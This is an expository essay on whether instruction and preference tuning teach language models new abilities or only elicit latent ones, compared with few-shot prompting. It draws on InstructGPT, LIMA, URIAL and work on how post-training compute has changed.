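# Eliciting the latent abilities of language models: instruction and preference tuning compared with few-shot prompting

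## Base models, prompting and tuning

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a very large body of text well. During post-training they adjust the weights again, with far less data, so that the model follows instructions and responds in ways people prefer. Users can also put worked examples of a task in the model's input, and the model will often continue in the same manner without any change to its weights.

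A pretrained model can often do more than a simple prompt reveals. If it improves after tuning, it may have learnt something new, or it may only have become more likely to use an ability it already had when asked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) favoured the second explanation, describing tuning as a way to "unlock" existing capabilities. Whether that is right, and whether a good prompt would have achieved the same, depends partly on experimental results and partly on how one defines an ability.

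### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining, before any tuning on instructions or preferences. It has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contrasts this objective with the one users care about, which is following their instructions helpfully and safely. The two objectives differ because a web page that contains a question may not contain the answer. The page may be an exam paper, or a forum post whose writer goes on to explain why he is asking. On such pages, the most likely text after a question is another question or some background, so a model that predicts them well will produce that instead of an answer.

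Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the usual responses of a base model. It may repeat the question, make up more questions, add context, or give an incoherent or unhelpful answer. A single output can also mix useful and useless behaviour. In a reply to rpglover64 (2023), *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, the LessWrong user Jozdien posted an example in which the base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, followed an instruction after a very simple prompt, but a few lines later was repeating itself and making up new questions.

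One example from Lin and colleagues is the question "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?" A bare prompt contains only that question. A base model might list solar and wind power, or it might continue the text with another question, such as which source is cheapest.

In a few-shot prompt, the same sentence comes at the end of a longer text. Two or three unrelated requests come before it, each with a finished answer, and headings mark where every request and answer begins. The natural continuation of that pattern is an answer, perhaps one as plain as "Solar energy, wind energy". Researchers also call this in-context learning, although the weights do not change and the effect disappears when the examples are removed. The headings have some effect on their own. Lin and colleagues found that a template with clear boundaries and no examples was enough to draw responses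 from base models consistently.

A tuned model gets the same bare sentence, but the software around it usually adds markers showing where the user's message ends, and often a standing instruction from the developer. The model answers because tuning has made an answer the most likely continuation of a request.

Prompting and tuning can be combined. A user can give a tuned model examples, and the tuning data may include few-shot prompts. For InstructGPT, some prompts stated the task directly ("Write a story about a wise frog"), some gave two frog stories and left the model to write another, and some contained only the opening of a story.

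### How developers tune a model

Tuning for InstructGPT had three steps, and they remain the standard way to explain the process.

Developers begin with instruction tuning. People write demonstrations, which are good responses to a range of prompts, and the developers train the model to predict those responses. Mechanically, this resembles pretraining on a small, carefully chosen text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports about 13,000 training prompts for this step and about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations and made the later comparisons.

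Next, the model produces several responses to each prompt, and people rank them. The developers use these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which training raises for responses that people preferred. The reward model is thus a cheap substitute for the labellers, with whatever tastes and blind spots they had.

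The developers then optimise the language model against the reward. The model writes responses to a further set of prompts (about 31,000, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's responses, fit a new reward model and repeat the process. The comparison and optimisation steps together are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is one form of preference tuning.

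A demonstration shows the model a response that it might never have written. In the optimisation step, the model generates the responses itself, and training makes some of them more likely. This looks more like selecting among existing behaviours than like instruction, though many rounds of selection can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

Direct preference methods achieve a similar goal more simply. In direct preference optimisation, the best known of them, developers train the language model directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point. Post-training today also commonly includes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, where an automatic check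 of the result provides the reward.

### When an ability counts as latent

The word "unlock" implies that the model already had the ability. Testing this claim requires a rule for deciding when a model has an ability it does not display, and the two obvious rules both fail.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the strictest rule. The evaluator fixes one question and one set of conditions, and the model has the ability if and only if it succeeds. A base model that answered the renewable-energy question with another question would lack the ability to name renewable sources, even if it named them all under a slightly different heading. This rule rules out latent abilities, because it treats any ability that a plain prompt fails to elicit as absent.

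Under the loosest rule, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Those conditions include the prompt, which can contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin give the example "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model returns the correct sum without doing any addition. If changes to the weights also count as conditions, nearly every ability would be latent in nearly every model, because developers with enough data and computation can train a great many abilities into a network that started from random numbers.

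Their remedy is to check how the output varies with the prompt. If the model is really adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". This check detects a prompt that contains the answer, but not a prompt or training set that teaches the model to add, because a model that has just learnt to add will pass, as will one that already could.

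A latent capability here means an ability that a model does not show under ordinary prompting but that a small intervention brings out. An intervention is small if it adds little information about the task, whether it is a prompt or a change to the model's weights.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why a little information can be enough to elicit an ability a model already has. Acceptable replies to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a model can give all of these but the prompt doesn't show which the user wants, one worked example may settle it. Choosing among four equally likely readings takes only two bits of information, none of it about how to add. A model that cannot add would need many examples to learn the rule itself.

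*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap under study. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits in a single example can elicit a large part of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability.

Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a model's ordinary behaviour, so researchers have to intervene and then work out how much the intervention supplied. Nobody has a natural threshold for how little added information an ability must need to count as latent. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure added information by the length of the shortest program that adapts the model to a task. They looked for a principled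 cut-off and concluded that there does not seem to be one. The amount needed also depends on the standard, since a hint may be enough for passable work but far too little for excellent work. Latency is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that an ability was latent is not very informative without specifying how much information was added and how good the resulting performance was.

### Ability, reliability and readiness

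A model can score higher after tuning for three reasons, which most evaluations combine into a single number. It may have gained a new ability, one that no small intervention would have elicited from the base model. It may have become more reliable at something it could already do some of the time. Or it may no longer need special prompting to use an ability it already had.

An increase in a model's readiness to attempt a task can look like an increase in ability. Suppose a base model receives 100 plain requests. It responds to 80 with further questions and attempts to answer the other 20, getting 15 right. After tuning, it attempts all 100 and gets 75 right. Its score has risen from 15 to 75, but its accuracy on the requests it attempts is still 75%. This comparison is fair only if the 20 requests it first attempted were no easier than the rest. InstructGPT's developers describe a milder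 real case, in which GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it but needed more careful prompting than the tuned models did.

Harding and Sharadin argue that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when it "tries", by which they mean only that the task is the best explanation of the output. An evaluator who follows them discards the 80 digressions instead of marking them as failures. They caution that the evidence for an ability is thin if few outputs count as attempts, and this caution applies to many base models.

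Format can also hide an ability. A scoring program may accept "The answer is 57" but reject "57". Donoway and colleagues note that models learn such conventions early in training, before any harder skill, and recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Ability is harder to separate from reliability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, it would produce any correct answer, but nobody would say it knows mathematics. Having an ability therefore requires some reliability. How much depends on the purpose, since a tutor that solves one problem in fifty is useless, but even one success at a dangerous task may be unacceptable.

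The dispute about tuning depends partly on which of these gains a study found. If tuning unlocks abilities the base model already has, we would expect a gain in readiness, and a prompt might produce the same gain. A new ability would count against both the idea that tuning only unlocks existing abilities and the idea that a prompt could do the same. Higher reliability is harder to classify, and much of the disagreement is about how to describe it.

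### Tasks with no answer key

This is simplest for arithmetic, where anyone can check the result. Many tasks people want language models to do have no answer key, and Harding and Sharadin give writing beautiful poetry as an example of a capability that is hard to measure with any benchmark fixed in advance. Researchers call such tasks subjective, but the word covers two situations that require different evidence.

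One way to evaluate a model is to judge the quality of its responses. A news article has many good summaries, but readers can still compare two of them, and they use roughly the same criteria, such as accuracy, coverage of the main points, and length. Evaluators usually report a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer one system's response to another's. Preference tuning suits tasks like this, and OpenAI's method for InstructGPT followed earlier work that applied it to summaries.

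People also differ in how they read emotion in text. One reader of the message "Well, that went exactly as planned" may hear amusement and another irritation, and neither is mistaken. If the task is to predict how one particular reader will label the message, the correct answer is the label she gives, which may differ from another reader's. To predict it, the model also needs information about her, such as her labels for earlier messages. A base model may have a latent skill at recognising emotions in text, but it can hardly have latent knowledge of how a stranger reads them.

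A standard reward model gives each response a single score, regardless of who is asking. This is a tolerable simplification for summaries, but for the emotion labels it amounts to predicting a typical labeller's choice, which fails for atypical readers. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that fitting a model to the average labeller may be undesirable in many cases, and that inputs on which people disagree about the desired behaviour needed more study.

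### Three views of what tuning does

The first view, from OpenAI, is that tuning unlocks abilities that the base model already has but that prompts alone do not easily reach. OpenAI reasons that tuning can teach the model little because it uses less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining.

Lin and colleagues argue for the second view, that a good prompt can do nearly as well as tuning. This view builds on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while tuning mainly selects a format and style.

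The third view is that tuning teaches models new abilities as well as eliciting latent ones. Its supporters, including critics of the hypothesis whom Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss, point to tasks where performance levels off only after substantial further training.

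## The case that tuning unlocks what prompts do not reach

In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that "one way of thinking about" the training was that it unlocked capabilities that were "difficult to elicit through prompt engineering alone".

This claim has two parts, that the abilities came from pretraining and that prompts do not easily bring them out. OpenAI's argument from the small tuning budget is relevant only to the first part. The evidence for the second is an experiment in which people compared InstructGPT's responses with those of a prompted GPT-3, and its strength depends a good deal on how much effort went into the prompting.

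### The argument from a small budget

Researchers often measure training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for one day. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that pretraining the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the same model on human demonstrations took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and the InstructGPT run with reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. The paper uses these figures to argue that tuning can make a model more helpful with little compute. OpenAI went a step further and inferred that tuning can teach a model little.

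People contributed very little data to InstructGPT's tuning. The demonstrations totalled about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels, based on the average lengths its developers report. For the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking of nine gives at most about 18.5 bits of information. Even if labellers had ranked nine responses for all 33,000 prompts, their rankings would hold at most about 610,000 bits, or less than 80 kilobytes.

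The developers also kept the model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. They penalised it at every token for drifting from the supervised version, and they mixed in eight pretraining examples for each response it generated so that it wouldn't lose older skills. Part of the 1.6% was therefore used to retrain the model on pretraining data.

All this makes it hard to believe that InstructGPT learnt much about the world from its labellers. But a small budget only sets an upper limit on what tuning can teach, and a percentage of pretraining computation is a poor guide to that limit. GPT-3's pretraining used so much computation that 2% of it is enough to train a modest language model from scratch. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on as much text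 as GPT-3, would need about 27 petaflop/s-days. The InstructGPT run used more than twice that.

Training that uses more computation doesn't always use more outside data, either. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed a great deal of computation but almost no outside data, because it learnt by playing against itself and had no human games to imitate. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provides an example of the reverse. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts post-training at 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, about 0.2% of the total. In those hours the company distilled the reasoning ability of its R1 models into V3 by training V3 on material they had produced. The 5,000 hours presumably leave out the computation used to train R1. V3 may already have had some of this reasoning ability, but the size of the post-training budget is not evidence either way.

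Eighty kilobytes of human feedback can't convey a language or a body of facts, but it can convey a rule of conduct, and InstructGPT seems to have acquired at least one that its developers did not want. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin, being a strong magnet, would pull the cannonball in. The developers suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model picked this up. Hedging is more a habit than an ability, but if feedback can convey a habit, it might also convey a short and useful procedure.

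### What post-training costs now

Post-training stayed cheap for some years after InstructGPT. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the example he analyses, that training let the model make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and the longer chains contributed much more to the performance gain than the training did directly. Such a large change in behaviour from so little training is close to what OpenAI meant by unlocking.

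The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models. The analysis estimated that the reasoning phase of training typically used 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, while the largest complete training runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 3, used more than 10²⁶. These figures come from different models, so their ratio is not the reasoning phase's share of any one model's training, but they suggest how much that phase could still grow.

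Some developers have since put much more computation into post-training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* noted xAI's statement that Grok 4 had received ten times as much reinforcement-learning computation as Grok 3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. That is more than fifty times the proportion for V3 a year earlier. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained the final model on their output and gave it more reinforcement learning.

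The highest figures are self-reported by Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company claims that post-training used more computation than pretraining the underlying model did. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the computation for a later model to "additional training and RL". This figure is harder to interpret because the company does not separate the two, and additional training may well include more next-token prediction on code, which is really pretraining.

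Other developers still use most of their compute for pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining took most of the GPU-hours for its largest model, while post-training took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

Published shares usually cover only the final training run, which is a small part of the computation a company uses. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development computation at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Post-training may need more unreported experimentation than pretraining. The Olmo 3 developers say they had to run each stage several times because the theory of post-training is less developed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* similarly notes that large-scale post-training requires testing and high-quality data.

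There is also no reason to treat 2% as the natural size of post-training, because the best share seems to depend on the total budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games and then on chess puzzles, dividing a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which pretraining always receives the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither result transfers directly to a commercial system.

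So the premise of OpenAI's argument no longer holds for models like these. A developer that spends a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining, or even more than it spends on pretraining, cannot say that post-training is too small to teach a model new abilities. This only partly weakens the original claim, because the growth has come mainly from reinforcement learning on checkable reasoning and coding tasks. Preference tuning on essays, advice or stories is closer to what InstructGPT was for. None of these figures isolates its cost, which may still be low.

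More computation doesn't mean that a model was taught proportionately more, either. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts, and each attempt may return very little information. Shen and colleagues' chess models received a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise, which is at most one bit for a whole line of play. Judging by computation can therefore lead us to overestimate what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and to underestimate what it learns from another model's worked solutions. To find out whether GPT-3 already had the abilities that InstructGPT showed, it is better to examine those abilities than to compare amounts of computation.

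### Skills that the tuning data hardly covered

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs, although more than 96% of its tuning data was in English and very little concerned code. This suggests that tuning did not have to teach each skill. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, also in French. Another prompt contained a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. InstructGPT explained it, while GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options labelled A to D.

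This is better evidence for the first part of OpenAI's claim than the budget is. GPT-3's failed response was in French, so the model could already produce the language, which a few stray training examples could not have taught it. Tuning made the model more likely to treat the text as a request. But the developers chose these examples by hand and did not count how often the behaviour occurred. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

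InstructGPT's scores on public tests with answer keys fit the same account. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the model worse than GPT-3 on several of them, including two tests of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the losses, and the model then beat GPT-3 on a test of common-sense sentence completion, but it still lagged in reading comprehension and translation. Labellers therefore preferred a model that was mostly no better than GPT-3 at the skills these tests measured, and slightly worse at some. We would expect this if tuning had made existing abilities easier to use. The scores don't rule out gains in skills the tests did not cover, such as planning a long piece of writing, and those skills matter most for open-ended requests.

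In another experiment, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both models were told to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the developers told both models to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Tuning had made the model respond more strongly to instructions in either direction, rather than making it politer in general. This complicates any comparison between tuning and prompting, because tuning also makes prompts work better.

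### The InstructGPT experiment

The claim that prompts do not easily reach these abilities needs a comparison with a prompted model, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* contains one. OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them with a screening test. The contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of the demonstration prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions and the developers needed some to start with. Some instructions yielded several training examples, so there were fewer distinct tasks than the total of about 13,000 suggests. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning, which they had typed into OpenAI's web interface while using an earlier InstructGPT model.

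These customers mostly wanted the model to write something. Open-ended generation, such as stories and advertisements, made up 45.6% of the prompts used for the rankings. Open questions accounted for 12.4%, brainstorming for 11.2%, chat for 8.4% and rewriting for 6.6%. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, the tasks most likely to have a single right answer, together made up only 8%. Summaries were only 4.2%, so an overall result from this mix is weak evidence about summarising in particular.

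The developers evaluated the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers rated each response from 1 to 7 and compared it with the response of the 175-billion-parameter model tuned only on demonstrations. Plain GPT-3 did worst. A few-shot prefix improved it substantially, supervised tuning on the demonstrations did better still, and reinforcement learning from the rankings did best. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix 71 ± 4% of the time.

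Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. The small model presumably did not know more or write better than one more than a hundred times its size. The likelier explanation is that the large model had abilities it was not applying to the request, and the labellers reasonably marked it down. This is perhaps the paper's most striking evidence that a base model can have substantial unused abilities. It also suggests that the ratings depended heavily on whether a response addressed the request at all, which is a matter of the model's readiness to use its abilities.

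In more specific ratings, labellers also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 and missed the task entirely less often. When a response was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The test prompts were clearly biased toward tuned models. People had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model, so they tended to be bare instructions, which don't suit a base model. The developers therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the version of InstructGPT trained with extra pretraining text did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

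This check deserves more weight than it usually gets, because many prompts written for GPT-3 already contained examples. One listed several products with their types and left the last type blank, and another began a list of baby names with Alfred and Theo. Their writers knew they were using a base model and had adapted the prompt to the task. InstructGPT kept its lead on such prompts, which is some evidence that the lead did not come only from GPT-3's failure to recognise an instruction. The evidence isn't decisive, since nobody knows how carefully the prompts were written, and some were so unclear that a reader could hardly tell what the customer wanted.

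### How hard anyone tried with the prompt

InstructGPT's developers chose the prefix that gave GPT-3 its 29% through a small competition, which they describe in a footnote. Two of them each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with their two best prefixes. The winner was the prefix whose results the reward model scored highest on a set of validation prompts. The developers then put it before every instruction in the evaluation.

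Two hours of informal work on the prefix cut the odds in InstructGPT's favour from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. A week of work might reduce them further.

The developers put far more than a week's effort into the tuned models, but for the prompted model they only chose among four candidate prompts. For tuning, besides using the contractors' work, they tried several learning rates and training lengths for the supervised models, chose the final versions by reward-model score, and then ran reinforcement learning on 256,000 generated responses.

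A single prefix also had to serve every kind of request. Someone who wanted a good advertisement or summary from GPT-3 would normally show it good examples of that kind of text. A general prefix could show that an answer follows a request, but it had little room to show what makes an answer good in each of ten categories, because the prefix, request and response together had to fit in about 2,000 tokens. The tuned model faced no such limit on the number of examples, since training had already adjusted its weights to reflect them.

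Using the reward model as the judge was fair in that it gave both sides the same target. But the reward model was trained mainly on comparisons between responses from supervised models. Responses from a prompted base model may have differed enough from these to make the reward model's scores less reliable, so it may not have picked the best of the four.

The developers wanted to know whether tuning gave customers a better product, and a quick prefix is a reasonable stand-in for what a customer might try. The tuned model won 71% of the comparisons, which clearly answers that question. The result also supports OpenAI's wording, taken literally. Two people who knew the model well spent an hour each on prompts and still lost most of the comparisons, so the behaviour was "difficult to elicit", at least for them and by that method.

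The result does not show that prompting could not have done as well. Showing that would require a serious attempt at prompting, with prompts suited to each task and comparable data and effort on both sides. The win rate alone also does not show whether InstructGPT won because it could do more or because it used the same abilities more reliably. The labellers who compared the outputs came from the same pool as those whose preferences trained the reward model, although the developers found that newly hired labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

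The size of the lead is also uncertain. InstructGPT beat the model tuned only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time, slightly more often than the 71% it managed against GPT-3 with the prefix, even though the prefixed model ranks lower overall. Pairwise preferences do not have to fit on a single scale, and labellers may object to different things in different opponents. But it would be unwise to treat 71% as a precise measure of the gap between prompting and tuning.

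The margin over the demonstrations-only model shows that the preference step contributed a lot. A few-shot prompt resembles a set of demonstrations because it shows the model what good responses look like, but it does not normally show the model several of its own attempts and indicate which were worse. If tuning provides something that ordinary few-shot prompts do not, it could plausibly be the information in the rankings.

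### Tuning on tasks with answer keys

At about the same time, other researchers were tuning language models on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language datasets with an instruction added to each task. Most of these tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text or answering questions about a passage, have an answer key. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reviews this work and reports that studies consistently found that tuning on many such tasks improves a model's results on tasks it did not train on, whether or not the prompt includes examples. So on tasks of this kind, tuning improved on few-shot prompting alone.

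InstructGPT's developers tested whether this sort of tuning would work well for their customers. They tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections, then used the reward model to choose the best checkpoint from each run. Both chosen checkpoints had been trained on 896,000 examples, about seventy times the number of prompts in the InstructGPT demonstrations. On customers' prompts, the two models beat plain GPT-3 but did worse than the model tuned on the demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time.

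Labellers rated these models about the same as GPT-3 with the winning prefix, so tuning on nearly 900,000 examples of the wrong kind of task helped no more than a prompt that someone had found in an hour. The developers attribute this to a mismatch between the datasets and customers' requests. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Public datasets also tend to be less varied than what people type. More training would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

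## The case that a good prompt elicits nearly the same behaviour

InstructGPT's developers put little work into the prefix they gave GPT-3, and a better prompt might have done much more. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right that tuning mainly selects a format and style, a prompt that selects the same format and style should bring out nearly the same behaviour. Some other prompts also seem to have done far better than that prefix.

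### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its usual form. They proposed that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people, where a subdistribution is a portion of all the text the model can produce. After pretraining on the web, a model can continue a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a patient, well-organised answer. According to the hypothesis, tuning makes the model give that kind of answer by default.

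If so, a small number of examples should be enough. To test this, Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with no preference tuning. They selected 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a public collection of tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were mostly written in the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, the researchers kept only well-rated answers of moderate length that did not use the first person.

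Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These rates include ties, so GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons. The commercial products had different base models from LIMA, so any difference in the results could come from pretraining as easily as from tuning.

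Only one competitor, a version of Alpaca, started from the same LLaMA model. Alpaca's 52,000 training examples were largely machine-written, and the workers tended to prefer LIMA, so a small, careful dataset was evidently better for this kind of tuning than a large, careless one. Similarly, giving a smaller LLaMA model up to sixteen times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve its responses, whereas filtering the data for quality raised their average score by half a point on a six-point scale.

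The most persuasive result concerns conversation. LIMA's training data contained no dialogues, yet the model could hold a fairly coherent one. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. They tested only ten conversations, but 30 dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so it must have had most of the ability already.

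The intervention was larger than "a thousand examples" makes it sound. The responses were long, and the whole set came to about 750,000 tokens, which is somewhat more than InstructGPT's demonstrations and more than any LLaMA prompt could hold. Training made at least five passes over the set.

LIMA is therefore evidence about how little data tuning needs. It does not directly test prompting, because Zhou and colleagues changed the model's weights and did not include a prompted LLaMA in the comparison. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that arguments for the hypothesis are based on separate facts: the small amount of data needed, the small number of parameters that need to change, or the possibility of controlling a model without changing any parameters, which is the only one of the three that concerns prompting.

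### Where a tuned model departs from its base model

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing tuned and base models one token at a time. One of their examples, the question "Who created the Superman cartoon character?", illustrates the method.

They first gave the question to Llama-2-7b-chat, a tuned model from Meta, and had it choose its most probable token at every step. Its answer began "Thank you for asking!" and named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". Then, for each token in this answer, the researchers gave the base model the question and all the preceding tokens of the answer, and checked where the tuned model's token came in the base model's ranking of possible next tokens.

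They called a position unshifted if the tuned model's chosen token ranked first under the base model, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. For example, after "comic book", the tuned model favoured "artists" over "writers" by 48% to 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%, which put "artists" third and made the position marginal.

Across 1,000 instructions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% of the tuned model's tokens were among the base model's top three. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly what Lin and colleagues call stylistic: "Thank", "However", "Here", "Remember", the numeral that starts a list, and refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were usually unshifted. The differences were greatest at the start of a response. Soon after the fifth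 token, the tuned model's choice was on average within the base model's top five.

Factual knowledge seems to come from pretraining. The base model ranks the names and dates highly by itself, and it is hard to see how tuning on general requests could have supplied them. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the view that instruction tuning mainly elicits what a model already has "dominant", and cites work in which teaching a model new facts at this stage made it hallucinate more.

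The percentages are weaker evidence about whole responses. A language model conditions each token on all the earlier ones, so one different token can change everything after it. If the base model always produced its most probable token, and disagreements were independent and equally likely at every position, its chance of reproducing the tuned model's first ten tokens would be 0.777 to the tenth power, or about 8%. The disagreements actually cluster at the start, so the real chance is probably lower.

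The divergence often doesn't matter, as with "writers and artists". But some of the tokens that Lin and colleagues count as stylistic determine what the response will be, not just its style. "Sorry" may commit the model to refusing, "However" to raising an objection, and the numeral 1 to writing a list.

The base model was also helped by continuing a text that the tuned model had begun. The tuned model's opening had already committed the text to answering the question, and once the answer had reached "created by Jerry", the base model needed only to complete a famous name. Many tokens also finish words or set phrases, which any competent language model would predict. A base model would probably agree with most of the tokens in an expert's essay that it could not have written. High agreement therefore shows that a base model can predict most tokens of a good response from the ones before them,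 but not that it could have planned the response.

A supporter of prompting can fairly reply that the base model may need only a good start. Lin and colleagues report that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" was enough to make a base model answer fluently. If a few early tokens have this much influence, a prompt may be able to produce the same effect.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a test of this idea. A base model with 70 billion parameters wrote most of each response, but a tuned model with 8 billion parameters supplied one word whenever the base model's most probable next token had a low probability. The small model presumably had little knowledge to add, yet its words narrowed the base model's range of likely continuations to something like that of a tuned model. This supports the claim that small, mostly stylistic changes have large effects. It is less clear that a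 prompt could do the same, because the tuned model intervened during the response, at the points where the base model was unsure. A narrower range of continuations is also not necessarily better.

### A prompt with three examples

In the second half of their paper, Lin and colleagues test a prompt they call URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"). In-context alignment means making a base model behave as an assistant with a prompt alone. The same 1,011-token text goes before every request.

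URIAL opens with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the system prompt for Meta's tuned Llama 2 models, followed by three example requests with answers. One request is for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer is a sympathetic refusal that suggests legal remedies. Another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the last is the question about renewable energy. The answers are distinctive mainly in their form. They open by engaging with the request, give numbered points with short explanations where that suits the question, and close in a friendly tone.

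To test the prompt, Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 instructions from existing collections. GPT-4 scored responses to the 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to the 200 malicious or provocative ones. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 show how much the choice of prompt matters. The average in the last column excludes safety.

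| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Average of six scores | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, template only | 2.90 | 3.16 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | 3.42 |
| Base model, examples retrieved to match each request | 3.72 | 4.03 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.34 |
| Tuned chat model | 4.47 | 4.36 |

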